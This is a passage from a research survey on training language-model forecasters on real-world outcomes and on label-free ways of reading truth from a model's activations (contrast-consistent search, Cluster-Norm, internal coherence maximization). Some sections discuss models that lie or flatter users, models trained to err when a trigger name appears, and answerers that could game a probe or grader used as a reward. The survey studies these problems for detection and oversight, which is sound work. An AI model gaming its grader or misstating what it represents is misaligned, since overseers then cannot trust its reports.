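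Suppose the four forecasts are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The scores are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22. Subtracting the average leaves −0.79, −0.10, +0.30 and +0.59, so the update reinforces the 80% forecast most, even if the evidence only justified 40%. Training on other events corrects this. If 40 of 100 similar events happen, the 60 that don't reinforce lower forecasts, and a forecast of 40% gets the best average score.

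Many training programs also divide by the spread of the group's scores, but Turtel and colleagues left this step out. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove that it can distort the target. Take an event with a true chance of 10%, and forecasts that vary slightly around 10%. Their scores vary nine times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread cancels this difference, so the occasions when the event happens count for a ninth of what they should. With large groups, the update then pushes the forecast as though the right answer were

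$$\frac{0.1/9}{0.1/9 + 0.9} \approx 1.2\%$$

Ye and colleagues found that dividing by the spread made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right.

### What the training changed

Turtel and colleagues trained the model on 5,120 questions with cutoffs from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on two sets with cutoffs from February 2025 onwards: 500 questions from the same pipeline, and 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. To measure calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten bins and averaged the gap between the stated probabilities and the share of events that happened. Lower is better for both measures in the table.

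| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

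The trained model beat a model from the same family seven times its size. But the untrained model had scored barely better than 0.25, the Brier score for always answering 50%. Giving every event the same probability $b$, the overall share of events that happen, scores $b(1-b)$. Turtel and colleagues don't report this share, but in a later dataset that they built with the same procedure, 28.5% of the test events happened. If the share was similar here, answering 28.5% to every question would score 0.204 on the generated questions, close to the trained model's 0.198. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning that most of the events in these questions don't happen.

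The Metaculus result is harder to attribute to guessing the base rate. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve to yes. Answering 30% to every question would give a Brier score of about 0.21, where lower is better, and the trained model scored 0.179.

### Five scoring rules with the same incentive

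All proper scoring rules favour honest forecasts, but they differ in how heavily they penalise a given mistake. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% rather than 1% improves the log score by 2.3, ten times the improvement from a forecast of 50% rather than 40%. The Brier score improves by 0.17 in the first case and 0.11 in the second.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether such differences matter in practice. Three of the authors work for Lightning Rod Labs and two are academics. The team trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions under five scoring rules, keeping the data and all other settings the same. The rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two from a family called beta scores. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. The test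 set had 965 questions, with five forecasts for each. In the table, discrimination is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

| Rule used in training | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
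| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Each trained row comes from a single random seed, and chance could account for most of the gaps between rules. The researchers repeated the Brier and log conditions with three seeds each. The Brier condition's Brier scores ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a range that includes the scores of four of the five rules in the table. On average, the log condition did slightly better than the Brier condition even on the Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), tied with it on discrimination, and remained better calibrated (0.043 against 0.066). The spherical rule and both beta rules had only one seed.

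The models differed more clearly in which errors they reduced than in how much they improved overall. The researchers used a statistical model to split each improvement into less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), less random noise, and more information about which events will happen. For the log-trained model, less bias cut the expected Brier score by an estimated 6.1%, less noise by 2.6% and more information by 1.3%. The figures for the Brier-trained model were 5.8%, 0.4% and 3.7%. In the repeated runs, the Brier rule again added more information and the log rule again reduced noise more. Less bias was the largest part of the improvement under all five rules, which fits the suspicion that these models mainly learn how rarely the events happen.

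With limited training, a proper scoring rule can also discourage guessing. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a model to name an outcome, such as Ukraine's next prime minister, and give a probability that the name was right. With a version of the Brier score as the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A guess with an honestly stated probability $p$ earns $p^2$ on average, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01, hardly more than the zero for "Unknown". When the researchers added one point for a correct name, which raises that average to 0.11, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so an honest probability still earns the most.

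### The resolver's mistakes

In *Future-as-Label*, the resolver never sees a forecast or the reasoning behind it, and it settles every question before training begins. A persuasive argument therefore can't change the record, and the answerer can raise its score only by choosing a better number. (Naming outcomes weakens this protection slightly. In the experiment by Chandak and colleagues, a small model compared the answerer's wording with the stored answer during training, so they used a different model for testing in case the answerer had learned to exploit the first one.)

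Turtel and colleagues write that resolver errors add noise without creating a reward that the model can influence. They are right about the model's influence, but the errors can also bias the recorded outcomes. If each event in a set has a 30% chance of happening, and the resolver misses a fifth of those that happen because it finds no report of them, it will record "yes" for an average of only $0.3 \times 0.8 = 24\%$ of the set.

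| Forecast | Expected Brier score against the record | Expected Brier score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.1824 | 0.2136 |
| 30% | 0.1860 | 0.2100 |

A forecast of 24% scores best under any proper scoring rule. If the test set uses the same resolver, the calibration check has the same error, so the 24% forecaster would appear perfectly calibrated and the honest one would appear six points too high. The Metaculus questions are a better check, assuming the researchers used the site's own resolutions.

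The distortion is larger for the kinds of events the resolver misses more often. If the resolver catches every famous event but misses 60% of obscure ones, the forecast that scores best for an obscure event with a 30% chance is 12%. An answerer can learn to make this adjustment from the questions alone, since they show which events are obscure.

Even random errors in recording outcomes change which probability is best to forecast. When such errors are rare, an answerer that only says yes or no still does best by telling the truth. But if the resolver records the wrong outcome for a random 5% of events, an event with a 1% chance is recorded as "yes" 5.9% of the time, so 5.9% becomes the best forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, work out a related case in which the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 5% random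 errors, a forecaster that knows every chance exactly gets a better log score by keeping its forecasts between about 9% and 91%.

Turtel and colleagues give no error rate for their resolver. Bosse and colleagues estimated one for a stronger system, in which three copies of Gemini 3 Pro search the web and Claude Opus 4.5 steps in when they disagree. An expert checked 100 of its 1,499 resolutions and found four errors. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9% from this sample (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). Two of the four errors were questions the system should have cancelled. The other two were a false "yes" and a false "no", which is too few to show whether the system errs more often toward one answer.

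The hardest questions needed a database search, or proof that some little-reported event had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took the lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. A majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that all the agents make. Accuracy also varies by subject. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, settled 89.3% of questions from the betting site Polymarket correctly, compared with 98.2% for answers from people. In a study of sports questions, language models got 99.7% right.

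### Rewards that wait for the world

When a system trains on forecasts of events that are still open, its forecasts could influence the outcomes, which is impossible with archived events. Han, Zhang and colleagues built such a system in April 2026, described in *FutureWorld*. Each evening at 20:00 it collects about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas will reach a certain temperature. A small language model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question, which the system stores. At 20:30 the next evening, programs look up the outcomes on the source websites, compute the Brier rewards and update the model. The researchers trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day.

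The main attraction of live training is that nobody can leak an outcome that doesn't exist yet. The drawback is that forecasts can become self-fulfilling again if people read them before the event. FutureWorld only stored its training forecasts, and they couldn't have changed outcomes such as the weather in Dallas, but a company that trained on forecasts its customers had read would run this risk. Turtel and colleagues mention that they are exploring training from feedback after deployment, but their study doesn't test it.

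Waiting also makes outcomes scarce, and each one carries little information. Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), isolated the second effect with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy treated each answer as a percentage and, in one condition, replaced it with the result of a single coin flip biased to that percentage. A small model trained on the true numbers answered correctly about 75% of the time. One trained on the coin flips did so about 65% of the time, which was worse than the roughly 67.5% achieved by rewarding only the correct format. When Levy trained models on real events that had resolved, they ended up answering 50% to every question.

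Levy then used current Polymarket prices as labels, which avoids waiting for events to resolve. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up closer to the prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, prices reflect what traders believe, so a model that learns to match them also learns the traders' shared mistakes. Training on real outcomes may also have failed for another reason. In a note from October 2026, Levy regrets dividing the rewards by their spread and says this weakens the results on outcome-based training. Turtel and colleagues later showed that a few thousand outcomes can be enough.

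Ye and colleagues ask for forecasts of each event on several dates before it happens, which turns 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. The resulting model forecasts better than one trained on a single date per event.

### Leaked answers

A model may have already learned the outcome of an archived event from its original training data. Turtel and colleagues state that all the events they used to train Qwen3-32B in *Future-as-Label* resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. But Chandak and colleagues, who trained smaller Qwen3 models, point out that the Qwen3 family has no official cutoff. When asked for one, the models usually give October 2023 or June 2024. Their developer released them in April 2025, after the last training questions in *Future-as-Label* and more than two months into its test period, so Qwen3-32B's original training data could have included some of the outcomes. The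 model's poor score before the forecasting training suggests that it had learned few of them. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by using only events from after their model's public release.

Search engines leak more later information than the fixed set of dated articles that *Future-as-Label* gives its model, so a forecaster that does its own research needs a search tool that excludes later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. Pages with strong leaks cut the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.10, a larger improvement than any training in this section achieved. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) therefore added several layers of their own filters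 to a searching agent, and they report that training improved its calibration by 30–40%. Chandak and colleagues instead used monthly snapshots of news sites and stopped a month before each question resolved.

A question can also give away its own answer. Chandak and colleagues had a model write questions from articles that reported the outcomes, and over 40% of the questions they first selected contained the answer. Training on questions that leaked the answer made the forecaster worse, perhaps because it learned to look for hints. Turtel and colleagues avoid this leak by writing each question from articles published before the event.

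### Questions that never enter the data

Choosing only questions that have resolved can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If it appears in a set of questions resolved by 2025, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of questions in one published dataset and 10% in another allowed this kind of inference.

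Less obviously, discarding questions that the resolver can't settle can bias forecasts even when every remaining label is correct. Suppose again that events of some kind have a 30% chance. The resolver settles 90% of the questions where the event happened but only 60% of those where it didn't, since it is hard to prove that nothing happened. Of 100 questions, 27 with the answer "yes" and 42 with the answer "no" remain, so the answerer learns to forecast 39%. This error pushes forecasts up, while missed events push them down, and the two won't necessarily cancel.

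FutureWorld discards questions when it can't find an outcome at the scheduled time. Over five days, this was an average of 35.65% of its questions. Some websites updated late, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. A model trained on the remaining questions learns mostly about events that run on schedule.

All these systems also train on short-range forecasts. The questions in *Future-as-Label* resolve within days or weeks, those in the comparison of scoring rules within 7 to 90 days, and FutureWorld's the next day. Archives can't easily supply longer-range questions, because the event must resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff and before training begins. Paleka and colleagues note that this window is shrinking as developers release models sooner after their cutoffs. To train on ten-year forecasts, a developer would need a model with a cutoff at least ten years ago.

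### Does the skill carry over?

Even for questions that do resolve, the evidence is mixed on whether training on one question format helps with others. Han and colleagues trained on yes-or-no questions and report gains on multiple-choice and numerical ones. But Chandak and colleagues found that training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions brought little improvement on open-ended questions, where the model had to name the outcome itself. Training only on open-ended questions didn't help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on a mixture of the two worked best overall.

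Chandak and colleagues also tested their final model on three standard benchmarks of factual and scientific questions unrelated to forecasting. Its calibration improved on all three, so learning to express uncertainty about events seems to help with expressing uncertainty about facts, at least on questions that have answer keys.

Nobody could yet score the forecasts for events up to 2028, so the researchers checked whether the forecasts were consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency, but the detailed results in its appendix show only 15% and 4%. The trained model did 46% and 37% worse on the check that compares an event with its opposite. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, so even the larger improvements would be weak evidence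 of accuracy. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that nobody has tested this kind of news-trained forecaster with real money or in tournaments against experts.

None of these tests shows whether a trained model forecasts the event or the resolver's record of it. Researchers could find out by taking questions on which the resolver often misses events, having people settle them carefully, and checking whether the forecasts match the people's answers or the resolver's, but Turtel and colleagues did not do this. The difference would matter most for claims that may never resolve. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an official took a bribe, but only a 3% chance that any newspaper will ever report it. A model that learned to predict the truth would answer 30%, and one that learned to predict what a resolver finds in the news would answer 3%.

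## Contrast-consistent search, a probe that looks for truth without labels

Counterfactual oracles and news-trained forecasters learn from a record of what happened, so they can learn the record's errors. Another approach uses no record and looks for the truth inside the model. Models can represent things they don't say, such as the former capitals that Yue and Vance recovered from a model that had stopped naming them. *Unsupervised elicitation* means getting a model to report what it represents as true without giving it any correct labels.

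*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), an influential method for answering yes-or-no questions using only the numbers that a model computes internally while reading them.

### How the search works

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer it computes a long list of numbers, the *activations*, for every word or piece of a word. A *linear probe* is a small formula that turns such a list $x$ into a probability:

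$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list $\theta$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers usually train the weights on labelled examples. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) instead uses the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false.

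1. Take a question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". This is a *contrast pair*.
2. Run both texts through the model and store the activations at the last word.
3. Normalise them. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and the average of all the "No" texts from each "No" text.
4. Train a probe on the pairs, without telling it which answers are right.

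Normalisation is meant to remove the effect of the last word, which is the most obvious difference between the two texts. Suppose one activation is 11 for true texts ending in "Yes" and 9 for false ones, while for texts ending in "No" it is 1 if they are true and −1 if they are false. If half the right answers are "Yes", the "Yes" texts average 10 and the "No" texts average 0. Subtracting each group's average leaves +1 for every true text and −1 for every false one.

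The probe gives a probability $p^+$ that the "Yes" text is true and $p^-$ that the "No" text is. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = \big[\,p^+ - (1 - p^-)\,\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first part asks the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe could manage that by always answering 50%, so the second part asks for confidence, by requiring one of the two to be close to zero. For the question about cats, different probes might give these results:

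| $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | Consistency part | Confidence part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

CCS answers the question by averaging $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. In the first row, the average is $(0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85$, so the answer is "Yes". Training adjusts only the probe, not the language model.

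### Which group is the true one

The last row of the table has the same loss as the first, but its answer is only 15% "Yes". Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss. CCS can therefore put a statement and its negation in different groups, but the loss doesn't identify which group contains the true statements.

Burns and colleagues used the labels of the test questions to decide which of the probe's two outputs meant "true", choosing the assignment that gave the higher accuracy. This takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it inflates the reported accuracy. A probe that is right on 30% of questions is scored as 70%, and no probe can score below 50%.

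The paper also describes a way to tell which group contains the false statements without using labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces another false statement, and the group it falls into is the false one. The paper does not test this method. In practice, a few statements that everyone agrees on would also show which group is which.

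### Results in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, news topics, story endings and questions about a passage. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any lean towards one answer. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS beat asking directly on four of the five models, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt.

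The most interesting result for detecting untruthful answers came from adding a misleading introduction to the prompt, made up of questions with absurd answers (one placed the 1992 Olympics on the Moon). This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, the introduction had little effect on most of the other models, and a version with correct answers had similar effects. The odd text may simply have disrupted UnifiedQA's answers, so this is weak evidence about models whose answers misstate what they represent internally.

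The consistency requirement also probably adds little to the probe's accuracy. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler variant that takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. This principal-component variant does not require probabilities to add up to 1, yet it was right 70.1% of the time.

### Using a probe to check or train an answerer

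Suppose an answerer says "Yes" to a question and CCS puts the probability of "Yes" at 0.15. A developer could have a person investigate the mismatch, or a training program could use the probe as the grader, giving a reward of 0.15 for "Yes" and 0.85 for "No". Burns and colleagues suggested something like the first use, looking for lies in models trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players profit from deceiving each other, but they didn't test CCS on deliberate lies.

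Probes trained with labels offer some support for the idea. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes usually still found the right answer, especially in the middle layers. The best of them used contrast pairs but learned from labels.

Using the probe as a reward is riskier, because training changes the activations that the probe reads. The answerer could raise its score by representing a false statement differently instead of correcting its answer. A developer can prevent this by reading the activations from a frozen copy of the model, though the copy won't include what the answerer learns later. Even with a frozen copy, if answers are longer than one word, the answerer can learn to choose wordings that the probe scores too highly.

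### Why other features have the same loss

All of this assumes that the probe has found truth. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a model to satisfy the same consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them perfectly:

1. Choose a property, such as whether the question has an even number of letters.
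2. If a question has the property, set $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$. If it doesn't, set $p^+ = 0$ and $p^- = 1$.
3. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency part is zero.
4. One of them is always 0, so the confidence part is zero too.

The loss is as low as it can be, and the probe's answers report the number of letters.

A second proof covers probes that are less than certain. If a probe gives the pair 0.9 and 0.2, subtracting each from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8. The sums, 1.1 and 0.9, are equally far from 1. The original confidence part of the loss is low only when a probability is near 0, which Farquhar and colleagues consider a quirk, so they use a version that is also low when a probability is near 1. The loss is then 0.02 for both pairs, although the answer has gone from 85% "Yes" to 15%. Subtracting from 1 on a chosen set of questions can therefore turn one probe into another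 that has the same loss but gives any answers one chooses.

The proofs don't show that training will find such probes, or that a linear probe can express them. The activations may contain no information about the number of letters, but they are much more likely to contain what somebody in the text believes. Suppose a model reads about a woman named Alice and two of its activations matter. The first is +1 if the text's answer is true and −1 if it is false. The second is +3 if Alice would agree with the answer and −3 if she wouldn't.

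| Question | Truth | Alice's view | Activations with "Yes" | Activations with "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | +1, +3 | −1, −3 |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | No | Yes | −1, +3 | +1, −3 |
| Is 17 a prime number? | Yes | No | +1, −3 | −1, +3 |
| Is the Moon larger than the Earth? | No | No | −1, −3 | +1, +3 |

The averages are already zero, so normalisation changes nothing. A probe that uses only the second number, with a weight of 1, assigns a probability of 95% to every answer that Alice agrees with and 5% to the others, and its loss is 0.002. As the weight grows, the probabilities approach 1 and 0 and the loss goes to zero, but the probe is still wrong about Sydney and 17. The loss of a probe that uses only the first number can also go to zero, but with a weight of 1 it is still 0.072. Training that starts from small weights therefore tends to find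 Alice's opinion first, because it is more prominent in the activations.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether this happens in real models, training 50 probes from different random starting points in each condition. In the simplest experiment, they randomly added "Banana" to half of a set of movie reviews and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS and two other label-free methods fell to 50% accuracy at identifying whether a review was positive. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

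Next, they described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and added a randomly chosen opinion of hers to each review. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and the smaller T5, but a version of T5 trained to follow instructions needed about five.

In these cases, a probe trained on labels still worked well, so the activations contained the right answer. But the experiment with Alice doesn't prove that the probes read her beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the text.

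Another experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's view of the text in question. Instead, the prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who gives a wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla then gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies but remained accurate on other topics. However, the texts that the probes judged ended with "Alice says" and a choice. Such a sentence is true if Alice would make that choice, so one could argue that these probes had found the truth.

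### Clustering before normalisation

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the added words do harm. "Banana" appears in both texts of a pair and should cancel out, but models also seem to represent combinations of features. Suppose one activation is +2 if a text says "positive" and ends in "Banana", or says "negative" and ends in "Shed", and −2 otherwise. Its average is zero for both the "positive" and the "negative" texts, so normalisation does not remove it. It has opposite signs within each pair, as truth does, but it separates the pairs by whether they end in "Banana" or "Shed".

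The proposed remedy is to sort the pairs into clusters first. Averaging the two activations in a pair cancels truth and leaves whatever both texts share, so pairs with "Banana" should end up together. Inside that cluster, every "positive" text has +2, and subtracting the cluster's own average removes that +2.

With the model Mistral-7B and movie reviews, this helped CCS a lot:

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clusters | Principal-component variant | The same with clusters | Probe trained on labels |
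|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues also found that the distractions had less effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Only a few of their Mistral probes tracked Alice's opinion, though most did no better than chance. The team couldn't reproduce the experiment with companies on any of three models.

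The improvement may not carry over to less tidy text. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added a professor's opinion to school mathematics problems, which cut the accuracy of most label-free methods they tested by over ten percentage points. Clustering did not appreciably improve CCS or its principal-component variant, possibly because the professor named a different number in each problem, leaving the pairs with no repeated phrase to cluster around.

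Clustering also can't remove a belief that the model works out for itself. If Alice would agree with "Yes" and disagree with "No", her agreement cancels out in the average of the pair, just as truth does. Laurito and colleagues say their method doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. In one of their tests, telling the model to interpret claims literally and avoid common myths raised the accuracy of CCS from 66% to 73%, and presenting the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith raised it to 76%. Clustering gave almost the same figures.

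### More conditions, or a short list of candidates

Another suggestion is to require more consistency, for example that "A and B" gets a high probability only if A and B both do. This would rule out the feature that separates "banana" from "shed". But Farquhar and colleagues point out that a person's beliefs are consistent in the same ways. If Alice believes that cats are mammals and that Sydney is the capital of Australia, she also believes that both are true. Later work on CCS hasn't removed this difficulty. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reformulates the method and accepts that every yes-or-no variable should satisfy the basic consistency condition. Canavan and colleagues mention more sophisticated conditions but did not test them.

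Burns has suggested that a model contains only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could find them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Nobody has counted such features in a large model, but even if there were only a few, researchers would need evidence about which one is the truth. Labels could provide that evidence for questions people can answer, but the method is least needed for those questions.

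### Approval from inside the model

CCS does not train the probe to win an outside grader's approval. Nobody rates the probe's answers during training, so a persuasive answer has no advantage. A labeller's misconception can't enter through the labels either, because they are used only to choose which group counts as true.

But a model trained on human writing also represents human opinions, and the probe can pick these up from the activations. The experiments show this most clearly for an opinion stated in the prompt, so a probe used to detect sycophancy could end up tracking the user's opinion too. After RLHF, a model might also represent whether a rater would approve of an answer. If raters approve of "Yes" and reject "No", a probe that reads this feature satisfies the loss perfectly, and a developer who used that probe as a reward would be training on approval again.

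The confidence part of the loss favors a probe for truth over a probe for popular belief on questions where people have no view but the model represents the answer. The belief probe would give both answers about 50% and have a loss of 0.25, while the truth probe could reach zero. This advantage disappears on popular misconceptions, because people are confident in them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that CCS reached only 63% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around such misconceptions, even when the researchers used the labels to choose the best layer and the better of the two signs.

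## Internal coherence maximization, labels chosen to fit one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (June 2025), by Jiaxin Wen, Zachary Ankner and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced a label-free method called *internal coherence maximization* (ICM). It reached 91% on TruthfulQA, compared with 63% for CCS in the same paper. ICM searches for a set of labels that a model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on those labels. It doesn't use activations.

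If the labels all follow a concept the model has learned, such as whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, the model should be able to predict any one of them from the others. The other labels don't help if there is no such concept. ICM therefore finds the truth only if the model already has the concept of truth for these claims and no other concept makes the labels easier to predict.

### How the search works

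ICM starts with a set of claims without labels and a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text. The *mutual predictability* of a set of labels $D$ is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to each label $y_i$ when its prompt contains all the other claims and their labels:

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Used alone, this sum can reward a useless set of labels. If every label is "True", the model can guess the next one without reading the claim. ICM therefore also counts contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, using simple rules. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be true, and two replies can't each be better than the other. The combined score is

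$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability against consistency. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims that a logical rule ties to labelled ones are much more likely to come up.
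3. Show the model the other labelled claims, and give this one the label that the model finds most probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination of labels for the two claims and choose the one with the best score.
5. Compare the score of the whole set with its previous value. If the score has risen, keep the change. If it has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

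The "temperature" $T$ falls with each step $n$ of the search, following $10/(1 + 0.99 \ln n)$, to a minimum of 0.01. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early lets the search escape from a poor set of labels that no single change would improve. The rule comes from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that imitates the slow cooling of metal.

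This example uses four claims: Australia's capital is Canberra, Australia's capital is Sydney, Turkey's capital is Ankara, and Turkey's capital is Istanbul. The probabilities in the table are invented, and $\alpha$ is 1 to keep the numbers small (the researchers started at 50).

| Claims labelled "True" | Pattern | Probability of each label, given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
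|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, Ankara | Capital | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Sydney, Istanbul | Best-known city | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| Canberra, Istanbul | None | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| All four | Always "True" | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

(The formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs twice, once in each order.)

Suppose the search begins with a random label that marks "Istanbul is the capital of Turkey" as true. It then picks the same claim about Ankara, and the model marks that as true too. Because the two labels contradict each other, the repair step compares the consistent alternatives. If the model has learned the capital of Turkey, the best alternative marks Ankara as true and Istanbul as false, which corrects the random label. In a test on TruthfulQA that started with all the labels wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

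Sydney and Istanbul are the wrong answers, but labelling them as true follows a clear pattern and creates no contradictions. This labelling loses only because the imaginary model predicts it a little less well. It would win if the model gave each label a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.70.

### What counted as correct

The researchers tested ICM with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and the 70B version on the other tasks. Each figure in the table is the model's accuracy on new examples after learning from one kind of label. The reference labels come from each benchmark, except on Alpaca, where each label comes from a single human rater.

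| Task | What the test counted as correct | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | Final answer and steps match the answer key | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer correct? | The benchmark's labels | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | Majority of four human raters | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
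| Which blog post did a man write? | Gender that the authors reported | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The GSM8K result is the clearest evidence about truth, because the answer to a school maths problem doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. However, another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked the intermediate steps against the answer key.

On Alpaca, "accuracy" means agreement with raters. ICM's labels beat those from single raters by 2.5 points, so the model could predict a typical rater's choice better from its own labels than from one person's noisy ones. If most raters prefer a confident reply to a correct one, ICM is scored as accurate for choosing the confident one.

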